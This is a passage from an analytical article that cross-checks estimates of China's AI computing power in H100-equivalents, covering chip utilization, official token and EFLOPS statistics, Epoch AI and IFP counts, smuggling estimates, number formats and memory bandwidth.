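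A match this close is partly luck even if both methods are sound. If both estimates are unbiased and both published ranges (1.8 to 4.8 million and 1.9 to 5.6 million) are 90% intervals, the estimates would typically differ by about a third. They would come within 2 percent of each other, as they do here, less than 4 percent of the time. The match is therefore hardly better evidence than a match to within a third would have been. It is also sensitive to the smuggling estimate used. Adopting the 660,000 H100e from Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* would raise Zakaria's total by 208,000, about four times the present gap between the two results.

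### Counting idle chips once

Corvino's last step divides 558,000 H100e by a whole-fleet utilization of 20 percent. ChinaTalk defines this as the share of all the chips China has ever purchased that are "doing anything at a given moment". Under that definition, the number of busy chips should be divided by 20 percent to get the total purchased. But 558,000 is the installed base, which is about twice the number of busy chips because it also includes inference chips idle between requests and training chips idle between runs.

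Corvino's own inputs give the number of busy chips:

1. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy.
2. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of 34,000 H100e.
3. Together, 271,000 H100e are busy at an average moment.
4. Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million H100e.

Corvino's range of 10 to 30 percent for whole-fleet utilization then gives totals from 2.7 million down to 0.9 million. A total of 2.8 million would require utilization slightly below 10 percent.

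ChinaTalk has not published this recalculation, and it depends on how the article defines "utilization." If Corvino's separate methodology document uses the word to mean the share of chips in service, busy or not, dividing 558,000 by 20 percent is correct. But then 2.2 million H100e would have to be in transit, in unfinished data centers or in reserve. That is hard to reconcile with Zakaria's count. Even if every AI chip ever made in China and every chip smuggled in during 2025 were out of service, they would account for only a little over half of the 2.2 million.

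### How many Chinese chips are idle?

The 20 percent is uncertain because Chinese reports describe both idle chips and a chip shortage. The most specific data come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that Chinese AI computing centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours (hours of one chip's time) in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites a similar 32 percent for the first half of 2024.

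These data cover only a small part of China's chips. Running 434,000 chips all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours, but the quantities behind Zakaria's count imply that about 4.8 million chips were physically in China at the end of 2025. Big internet companies probably account for much of the difference, since they use many of their chips themselves.

Other estimates are slightly lower. The research institute of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, puts average use at about 30 percent. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reports that Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, puts it below 30 percent. By Zhang's account, chips run on average at only 60 percent of their rated speed, and only 50 percent of their capacity has work to do. Multiplying the two gives 30 percent.

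The 0.5 is the more relevant number for Corvino's calculation. Corvino converts tokens into chips at a rate meant to reflect a chip's real speed, so the workload estimate already accounts for chips running slowly. Counting that slowness again as idle time would make the total too high. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five meanings of "utilization" in the Chinese industry, from the share of cabinets that contain equipment to the share of a chip's capacity that does useful training. A figure of 20 or 30 percent is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it measures.

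The choice matters a great deal:

| Share in use | Basis | Total with Corvino's method | Total counting idle chips once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low end of Corvino's range | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | Corvino's central value | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | Inspur, and the high end of Corvino's range | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 36.8% | CAICT, 2025 | 1.5 million | 0.7 million |
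| 50% | Zhang's figure without the loss of speed | 1.1 million | 0.5 million |

Low averages also hide large differences between chips. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports a shortage of advanced computing power while weaker chips sit underused, partly because of incompatible software. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026) reports that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, while most centers with chips from smaller brands stand idle.

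If that is right, the idle brands are too small to explain a figure of 20 percent. Nvidia and Huawei supply 88 percent of the computing power that Zakaria counts inside China, so even if every other chip were switched off, only 12 percent would be idle. But Guo also reports that the largest centers, with 10,000 chips or more, use only 25 to 40 percent of their servers' capacity. "Full" in such reports probably often means that customers have reserved all the chips, not that all the chips are working.

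The companies that develop and serve leading models describe a shortage of computing power. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no chips in the company's cloud were idle. Parallel Technology, which rents out computing power, reports that 90 to 95 percent of its capacity is in use. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article based on visits to several prominent Chinese AI companies, concludes that a lack of computing power is holding them back. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) cites an analysis that identifies restricted access to high-end chips as the heaviest cost burden on Chinese AI. Companies have reasons to overstate demand for their services, but a developer short of chips is unlikely to leave four fifths of them unused.

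Idle chips and a shortage can coexist because those who build computing centers are often not those who need them. According to Huxiu, local governments judge projects by money invested and capacity installed, while AI companies care about cost and reliability. ChinaTalk describes firms that bought chips on speculation in 2023 and 2024 and scattered them across small data centers that nobody could use for a large model. It gives typical utilization rates of 40 to 60 percent for public clouds, 25 to 40 percent for government clouds and at most 5 percent for private installations. In November 2026 Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference that the available chips are often of the wrong type, in the wrong place or free at the wrong time of day, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

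Reports of empty data centers are weaker evidence. A JPMorgan report cited an estimate that up to 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle, but Huxiu objects that this figure mixes AI data centers with ordinary ones. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, map more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and call the belief that "China is empty" a lazy assumption. They accept that vacancy is high, but attribute it to the industry's history of building for small customers, and find that companies are filling AI data centers remarkably fast. Vacancy also measures unused space in buildings, including halls with no servers, so it doesn't show how many chips are idle.

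The evidence suggests a figure above 20 percent for chips in service, perhaps 30 to 50 percent. Corvino's fleet also includes chips that aren't in service yet. If those were a quarter of the fleet, 30 to 50 percent of the chips in service would be 23 to 38 percent of the whole fleet. Counting idle chips once, that gives a total of only 0.7 to 1.2 million H100e. Zakaria's 2.8 million can also be right only if China does much more AI work than Corvino estimates.

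### Do both estimates cover rented chips?

Zakaria's total includes 1,026,000 H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Corvino counts chips that China has "purchased", which, taken literally, excludes rented chips. The comparable supply-side figure would then be 1.82 million, making Corvino's 2.8 million more than 50 percent too high. If idle chips were counted once, Corvino's total would instead be about a quarter too low.

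Corvino may have meant to include rented chips, since the article estimates the needs of China's whole AI industry and suggests that such an estimate could help reveal how much Chinese companies rent. But in that case the estimated workload is too small for the number of chips. If Chinese companies kept the rented chips busy half the time, those chips alone would do 513,000 H100e of work, almost twice the 271,000 that Corvino estimates for all of China. To fit that estimate, the rented chips could be busy at most 26 percent of the time, even if every chip inside China were idle.

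The two estimates have matching totals but contradict each other in their details. With 50 percent of rented chips and 30 percent of chips in China busy, Zakaria's count implies a workload of 1.06 million H100e, about four times Corvino's. So either Chinese companies rent far fewer chips than Zakaria thinks, or they do far more AI work than Corvino thinks.

### What official token counts imply

China's government publishes a count of tokens that can be used to check the workload. Daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). By March 2026 it had passed 140 trillion, a senior statistics official announced (TechNode, *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March*, 2026).

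A reader of ChinaTalk pointed out that at Corvino's rate for companies, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, 140 trillion tokens a day would require 7.3 million H100e. Dividing that by 20 percent would give a Chinese stock of 36 million H100e, more than existed worldwide.

DeepSeek has disclosed enough about its own service to calculate a measured rate. Atlas Cloud's *Cross Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures for 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025:

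1. DeepSeek's models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, or 776 billion in total.
2. The service used 226.75 servers on average, each with eight H800s. That is 1,814 chips, or 43,536 chip-hours.
3. Dividing the tokens by the hours gives 17.8 million tokens per H800-hour, which is the same as per H100e-hour.

The cost confirms the number of hours. DeepSeek reported a daily cost of $87,072 and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives 43,536 hours again. Zhidongxi (2025), a Chinese technology outlet, gave the same cost when DeepSeek published the data.

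More than half of the tokens read, 342 billion, came from stored text, which takes little computing power to reread. Without those tokens, the rate is 10.0 million per H100e-hour, which is the better rate to use if the official count leaves out stored text.

| Tokens a day in China | Busy H100e at 0.8 million tokens an hour | At 10.0 million | At 17.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion (end of 2025) | 5.2 million | 418,000 | 234,000 |
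| 140 trillion (March 2026) | 7.3 million | 585,000 | 327,000 |

The rate therefore changes the answer by a factor of up to 22. The reader's objection shows that 0.8 million is too low as an average for China, but not that ChinaTalk's total is too low.

DeepSeek's rates are not a reliable average either, because providers differ in efficiency and model size. Processing rates also depend on the type of chip. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that each H20 server run by engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, read 16,500 tokens and wrote 5,700 per second. The SGLang Team's H100 servers each read 52,300 and wrote 22,300. Assuming eight chips in each server, an H20 does about a quarter to a third of an H100's work on these tasks, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e. A fleet with many H20s can therefore process more tokens than its H100e total suggests.

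Even DeepSeek's rates imply more work than Corvino found. Recommendation systems, surveillance and similar uses make up 75,000 of Corvino's 237,000 H100e for inference and mostly don't involve tokens of this kind. That leaves 162,000 for the rest of inference, compared with 234,000 to 418,000 in the table for the end of 2025. Adding the 75,000, and the 34,000 for training, to the table's range gives 343,000 to 527,000 H100e of busy chips. At a whole-fleet utilization of 20 percent, with idle chips counted once, China's total would be 1.7 to 2.6 million. At 30 percent it would be 1.1 to 1.8 million.

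Lower efficiency at other providers could explain the remaining gap. The workload that fits Zakaria's count, 1.06 million H100e, implies an average of 4.4 million tokens per H100e-hour, a quarter of DeepSeek's rate. That is quite plausible, since many providers are less skilled than DeepSeek. The official token count is therefore compatible with 2.8 million H100e, but also with half as many.

The official figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives an annual total that averages 58 trillion tokens a day. If daily use had grown at a constant rate from 1 to 100 trillion, the average would have been about 22 trillion. Even if it had risen by the same amount each day, the average would have been only about 50 trillion. Either most of the growth came early in the year, which would not be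 exponential, or the annual total includes tokens that the daily figures leave out.

### How wide should the supply-side interval be?

Zakaria's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e assumes that the errors in all four pools go in the same direction. If they are independent instead, a standard approximation is to square each pool's distance from its central value to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root:

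| Pool | Central value | Distance to low end | Distance to high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 68,000 | 107,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 259,000 | 893,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 344,000 | 196,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 426,000 | 774,000 |
| Total, errors fully shared | 2,845,000 | 1,097,000 | 1,970,000 |
| Total, errors independent | 2,845,000 | 610,000 | 1,203,000 |

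If the errors are independent, the interval is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e, about 40 percent narrower than the published one. This approximation is rough because some of the ranges are lopsided, especially the one for smuggled chips. If the smuggling estimates for 2024 and 2025 are also independent of each other, the interval narrows slightly further, to about 2.3 to 3.9 million.

However, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the estimates for smuggled and rented chips both depend on how much activity journalists have missed. If they have missed more than Zakaria assumes, both estimates are probably too low. If the errors in these two estimates are fully shared and the errors in the others are independent, the interval is about 2.1 to 4.5 million. Some errors offset each other, as when chips counted as smuggled are actually rented abroad.

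Corvino's published total of 2.8 million is well inside all of these intervals. The recalculated total of 1.4 million is below all of them, although its range, 0.9 to 2.7 million, overlaps with each.

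## Do other counts of China's computing power agree?

Other counts broadly agree with ChinaTalk's count of the chips inside China. Chinese government statistics and Epoch AI's data put the total at about 1.6 to 2.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's count without rented chips is 1.82 million. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, gave a much higher total of 4.6 million, but that figure includes rented chips and is for a later date. Most of the difference is probably real growth. None of these counts is a good check on the million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad.

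| Source | Date | Includes rented chips? | Original figure | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, all four pools | End of 2025 | Yes | 2.84 million H100e | 2.84 million |
| ChinaTalk, without rented chips | End of 2025 | No | 1.82 million H100e | 1.82 million |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | No | Implied by published shares | 1.8 to 2.0 million |
| Industry ministry | End of 2025 | No | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.61 million |
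| Industry ministry | End of March 2026 | No | 1,882 EFLOPS | 1.90 million |
| Industry ministry | End of June 2026 | No | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.21 million |
| National Data Administration | End of July 2026 | No | 2,450 EFLOPS | 2.48 million |
| Industry ministry | End of September 2026 | No | 2,592 EFLOPS | 2.62 million |
| IFP | Late 2026 | Yes | 4.6 million H100e | 4.6 million |
| IFP, forecast | 2027 | Yes | 8.8 million H100e | 8.8 million |

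### Chinese government statistics

About once a quarter, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a figure for the country's "intelligent computing power", meaning its capacity for AI. The figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second). In April 2026 a vice minister announced 1,882 for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The figure rose to 2,185 by the end of June, according to 周 and 唐's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), and to 2,592 by the end of September, according to 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). The ministry was still using the September figure in late November, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026).

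*截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports that a second agency, the National Data Administration, gave a total of 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July. That is slightly higher than the ministry's figure would have been, about 2,320 EFLOPS, if it grew steadily between June and September. The two agencies therefore probably don't count exactly the same machines.

An EFLOPS figure is hard to interpret without its number format. Both agencies specified 16-bit numbers (FP16) in the summer of 2026. CAICT, the government research institute, had also specified FP16 for its figure of 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, published in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025). The ministry reported growth of 177 percent in the year to June 2026, which implies 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, close to CAICT's figure. The series has therefore probably used 16-bit numbers since at least mid-2025.

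An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one EFLOPS equals about 1,011 H100s. The result is comparable with ChinaTalk's 8-bit unit, since the choice between 16 and 8 bits hardly changes how chips compare with one another. But if the agencies had used another format for their totals, the conversion would come out very differently:

| Assumed format | Operations per second of one H100 | H100e at the end of 2025 | H100e at the end of September 2026 |
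|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 1.61 million | 2.62 million |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 0.80 million | 1.31 million |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 trillion | 24 million | 39 million |

The 32-bit result for 2025 exceeds the world's stock of about 20 million H100e, so the official total can't be in 32-bit operations. The 8-bit row matters more, because chipmakers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes the chip can skip zeros. An H100's sparse 16-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as the 8-bit speed used here. If data center operators report sparse speeds for their Nvidia chips, the official total overstates how many H100s those chips equal by a factor of two.

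### Older Chinese figures use a different scale

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the same ministry put China's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI. The Digital China Summit (2025) quotes a ministry figure of 748 EFLOPS for AI alone in the first quarter of 2025. China's AI capacity can't have grown eightfold in three months, so the ministry must have changed its method. The older figures probably used 32-bit numbers, for which the same chips have much lower ratings.

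Both scales also appear in CAICT's report. It gives 788 EFLOPS for AI nationwide, but only 215.5 EFLOPS for all computing power in China's eight national data center hubs a few months earlier. By July 2026, those hubs and three smaller zones held more than 85 percent of the country's AI capacity.

A government plan translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, set a 2025 target of more than 300 EFLOPS, with 35 percent of it, or 105 EFLOPS, for AI. The 1,590 EFLOPS reported for the end of 2025 would be 15 times that AI target, but the comparison is misleading because the two figures use different scales.

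谷 reports that the market research firm IDC and Inspur counted 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, a figure that fits the newer scale. They forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, but the ministry's figure was more than 50 percent higher. IDC also projected 2,782 EFLOPS for 2028, according to Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025), and the ministry's total had almost reached that level by September 2026. Either China built much faster than IDC expected or the ministry counts machines that IDC leaves out.

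### Which machines do the official figures cover?

The statistics cover computing centers in China, so they exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. They may include some smuggled chips, although operators that fear American sanctions have a reason not to report them.

The official total at the end of 2025, 1.61 million H100e, is 12 percent below ChinaTalk's count of chips in China. If the official total excludes smuggled chips, it should be compared with ChinaTalk's 1.37 million for legal imports and Chinese-made chips, and is 18 percent higher. Either way, the difference is small compared with ChinaTalk's range of 1.1 to 3.0 million for chips inside China.

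The official figure is the best outside check on Zakaria's count, because the agencies don't have to infer Nvidia's sales from its revenue or guess how many smugglers escape detection. It also supports the chip count over the workload estimate, because Corvino's method gives about 1.4 million H100e if it allows for idle chips only once, and the official figure is higher even without rented chips.

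But the official count also has weaknesses. In July 2026, the national monitoring platform covered 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59 percent. The agencies must rely on other reports or on estimates for the rest. Local governments have a reason to report high figures because they are judged partly by how much capacity they install.

The growth is also suspiciously uneven. The ministry reported 146 percent growth in the year to September 2026, which implies a total of about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. The total then rose by 536 EFLOPS in three months, after rising by only 40 in the second quarter of 2025. That increase equals about 542,000 H100e, more than all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. Some of the new chips in the count had probably been running for a while before the ministry counted them.

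Growth in 2026 is easier to explain. The total rose by about 1.01 million H100e between December and September. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026 and attributes 80 percent of Chinese output to the company, which implies about 1.1 million for all Chinese makers. Nine months of that output would be about 825,000, so imported and smuggled chips would have to supply only about 190,000.

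The ministry wants to reach 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 9.9 million H100e, by 2030, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). To get there, capacity would need to grow only about 37 percent a year from September 2026, a quarter of the latest rate. The plan includes sites with 100,000 chips or more. At the end of June, China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 chips.

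### Is China's computing power "6,000 times higher" than estimated?

A South China Morning Post article compares the ministry's April figure, 1,882 EFLOPS, with the combined speed of the Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Star ran it under the headline *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. A factor of 6,000 implies that the Chinese machines on the list total about 0.3 EFLOPS.

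The Top500 measures how fast a supercomputer solves a set of equations with 64-bit numbers. The ministry adds up the rated 16-bit speeds of AI chips, which are far higher. The article acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120 to 230 by the Top500's standard. That alone reduces the factor from 6,000 to between 400 and 700.

Even this adjustment is rough, because the difference in speed between 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic varies from chip to chip. An H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. For the processor in LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, the ratio is only four, according to ratings in Dongarra (2026). Some AI chips hardly support 64-bit arithmetic.

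Most of the remaining gap comes from a difference in coverage. Entry to the Top500 is voluntary, and China stopped submitting its most advanced machines amid tensions with the United States. The list also ranks individual supercomputers, while most AI chips are in commercial data centers whose owners have little reason to enter. The same comparison gives an absurd result for Google, whose roughly 5 million H100e come to about 4,900 EFLOPS in 16 bits, 2,700 times the speed of El Capitan, the American machine that led the list.

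The 1,882 EFLOPS equal 1.9 million H100e, about what ChinaTalk and Epoch AI had already found by counting chips, so the figure isn't evidence of chips that those counts missed.

### Epoch AI's total for China

Epoch AI published no single total for China in its April articles, but two sets of its figures imply nearly the same total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google owned about 25 percent, or 5 million H100e.

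1. If 5 million is 25 percent, the world total is about 20 million H100e.
2. Just over 5 percent of that is a little more than 1 million. This covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, without smuggled or rented ones.
3. Adding Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives about 1.7 to 1.8 million.

In its smuggling study, Epoch AI writes that 660,000 smuggled H100e would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. It also describes the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling allegations as a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies up to 1.2 million legal and domestic H100e, and adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to about 1.8 to 1.9 million. Because these fractions are rounded, they support only a range of 1.8 to 2.0 million.

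On 15 April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its data because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent, which made China's share look slightly too small. It didn't affect the number of Chinese-owned chips.

Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put China's total between about 1.4 and 2.8 million H100e.

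Adding ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 rented H100e to Epoch AI's central total gives 2.8 to 3.0 million. That is close to ChinaTalk's 2.5 to 2.8 million, but the two counts share much of their data. Of the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, 1.14 million, or 63 percent, come from Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's legal sales and Huawei's chips. If Epoch AI has misjudged Huawei's production, both totals are wrong by the same amount.

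ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates also both build on Grunewald and Fist's CNAS study, and Epoch AI thanks Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist for feedback. Only about 30 percent of ChinaTalk's total for chips in China comes from Zakaria's own work on AMD, the smaller Chinese makers and smuggling in 2025. Even the 2025 smuggling estimates draw on some of the same evidence, including the Supermicro indictment.

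Epoch AI's total is mainly useful for checking ChinaTalk's arithmetic and its choice of smuggling estimate. The Chinese statistics are a better test of whether the underlying chip count is right.

### Why does the Institute for Progress get 4.6 million?

IFP's estimate covers the same four pools as ChinaTalk's. According to ServerNews's summary of a South China Morning Post article, IFP puts the total at 4.6 million H100e and expects 8.8 million in 2027. Rented chips account for about 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million at the end of 2027. ServerNews describes the 4.6 million as the current level but also writes that the total will nearly double in 2027, so the figure may be a projection for the end of 2026.

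IFP and ChinaTalk have almost the same number of rented chips. The whole difference between them is inside China, where IFP's figures leave about 3.6 million H100e and ChinaTalk counted 1.82 million a year earlier. Adding a year of new chips to ChinaTalk's count shows how much of the gap is growth:

| Chips inside China | H100e |
|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's count at the end of 2025 | 1.82 million |
| Made in China in 2026 | 1.10 million |
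| Licensed H200s received | up to 0.08 million |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 0.31 to 0.62 million |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 3.3 to 3.6 million |

In ChinaTalk's estimate, the lower smuggling figure assumes that 2026 was like 2025, and the higher one comes from trade statistics. China's customs office records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sends the server. According to Nanos and colleagues, China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Some of the difference comes from ordinary servers that went through a third country. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion paid for about 141,000 H100e, and at that rate $11 billion would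 buy 620,000.

Nanos and colleagues also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s draws up to about 14 kilowatts. Ignoring power for cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.1 million if all were B200s. The lower figure is close to the sum of Epoch AI's 660,000 through 2025 and the 620,000 from the 2026 trade data. If the higher figure is right, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have both greatly underestimated smuggling.

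If IFP's 4.6 million is for the end of 2026, growth explains 84 to 100 percent of the difference between it and ChinaTalk's estimate. If it is for October, growth at the same rates explains about 70 to 85 percent, and the rest comes from different methods.

This calculation depends heavily on Huawei's output, on which IFP and Epoch AI have disagreed. Feith, in a Hudson Institute publication, quotes an IFP estimate that Huawei would make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip that performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so IFP's range is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's 880,000. With that range for Huawei, the total inside China at the end of 2026 would be only 2.4 to 3.0 million. Unless IFP has since raised its Huawei estimate, its own total could then be right only if the 2025 stock were larger,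 or smuggling much higher, than the amounts assumed in the table.

Corvino's scenarios for the end of 2026 require about 5 million H100e if inference doubles and 11 million if it grows fivefold, both more than 4.6 million. But fivefold growth would keep only about half of 4.6 million H100e in use, so that many could be enough if fewer chips sit idle than Corvino assumes.

IFP's forecast for 2027 looks less reliable. IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of the 8.8 million H100e, or 5.7 million. If all 2.8 million rented H100e are American designs, another 2.9 million would have to be inside China, three times the number ChinaTalk counted there at the end of 2025. The forecast also predates the November rule on remote access and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping licensed chips to China. IFP published it to argue for tighter controls on renting, smuggling and legal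 sales, and the United States has since tightened controls on renting.

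## What does a total in H100-equivalents leave out?

A total in H100-equivalents adds up the rated computing speed of chips. It leaves out how fast they read their memory and exchange data, how good their software is, and how many of them work in one place. For training large models, 2.84 million H100e probably overstates China's strength, because Huawei's chips lose much of their rated speed in training. For running finished models, it may understate China's strength, because each H20 adds little to the total despite its fast memory.

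In April 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that weak chips wouldn't hold China back because it has enough energy to combine four or ten times as many. Huang also said that 7-nanometer chips, such as Huawei's, are essentially equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. When the host objected that a 910C has only a third to half of an H200's performance, Huang answered that China uses "twice as many". Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China, so Huang had a commercial interest in arguing that withholding them achieves little.

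ChinaTalk replied that two countries with the same total can have very unequal abilities. It also dismissed Huang's claim that China makes 60 percent of the world's "mainstream" chips, since that category includes chips for cars and washing machines. ChinaTalk's count of 2.84 million H100e excludes such chips.

### Two countries with 2 million H100e each

ChinaTalk illustrates its argument with two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e:

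| Chips | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Newest Nvidia chips, such as Blackwells | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Middle tier, such as H100s or Huawei 910Bs | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Older or weaker chips, such as H20s | 650,000 | 6.5 million |
| Total | 1.55 million | 7 million |

Nvidiana keeps its best chips in a few well-connected data centers, while Huaweiopolis has scattered its few good chips. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of leading models, and that more chips wouldn't help Huaweiopolis.

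The article doesn't show how the chips add up to 2 million. With the weights ChinaTalk uses for China's chips, Nvidiana has about 1.6 million H100e and Huaweiopolis 1.3 to 1.6 million, so they are still roughly equal.

The chips inside China look more like Huaweiopolis's than Nvidiana's. The roughly 4.8 million chips there average 0.38 H100e each, compared with 0.29 in Huaweiopolis and 1.3 in Nvidiana. But China can also rent much stronger chips abroad, which ChinaTalk's example leaves out.

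### Number formats

Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the amount of data it has to move. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so developers have to choose carefully where a model can tolerate the loss of precision. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support 4-bit arithmetic, unlike the H100, but a unit based on 8-bit speed doesn't count this advantage.

ChinaTalk is right about the principle, but it puts the B200's dense 8-bit speed at about 10 petaFLOPS (10,000 trillion operations per second), more than twice the true figure. Nvidia lists a sparse rating of 72 petaFLOPS for eight B200s, which includes operations the chips skip because they involve zeros. The dense rating is half that, 36 petaFLOPS, or 4.5 per chip. ChinaTalk may have used a sparse rating by mistake, since Lockwood lists the related GB300 at 5 petaFLOPS dense and 10 sparse.

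The table shows how the weights change if each chip uses its fastest format. The figures for the Ascend 950 come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit petaFLOPS | H100e | Dense 4-bit petaFLOPS | Weight in fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | not supported | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 | 0.77 | not supported | 0.77 |
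| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A B200 is usually counted as 2.5 H100s, which fits versions of the chip that reach 5 petaFLOPS. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, also gains speed from 4-bit arithmetic, but less than the B300 does. A B300 is 4.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950 with 8-bit numbers and almost 7 times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

Even "8-bit" is ambiguous for the newest chips. Nvidia has almost dropped support for 8-bit integers (INT8) from the B300, which performs only about 190 trillion dense INT8 operations per second. Measured by INT8 alone, a B300 would count as less than a tenth of an H100. The H100-equivalent gives a sensible result for the B300 only because its definition also allows 8-bit floating point (FP8).

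### Memory bandwidth

A model processes a request all at once but generates its answer one token at a time. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, generating a token for a single user takes one or two operations per byte read. An H100 can perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle for almost all of that time.

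Providers reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, because the chip can then use each parameter for all of them after reading it once. How useful a chip is therefore depends on how many users share it. The H20 shows this well, because it has faster memory than the H100 (4.0 against 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware) but much slower arithmetic. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each:

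1. An H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second for one user. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds and can write 57.
2. Each token takes about 140 billion operations. While reading the parameters once, the H20 has time to calculate tokens for about 37 users, and the H100 for about 295.
3. With more than 37 users, arithmetic slows the H20 down. At 295 users, the H100 produces 6.7 times as many tokens.

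This calculation ignores the memory that each user's conversation uses, which in practice keeps both chips from serving so many people. But it explains why an H20 can be worth from 0.15 to 1.2 H100s. It also explains SemiAnalysis's much-quoted claim, made when the H20 was new and later repeated by the Institute for Progress, that the chip is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* likewise says that the H20 has a 20 percent higher peak rate, and that its waits between tokens are 25 percent shorter when it serves few users. The engineers at Ant Group, who served many users at once, got a quarter to a third of an H100's output from each H20.

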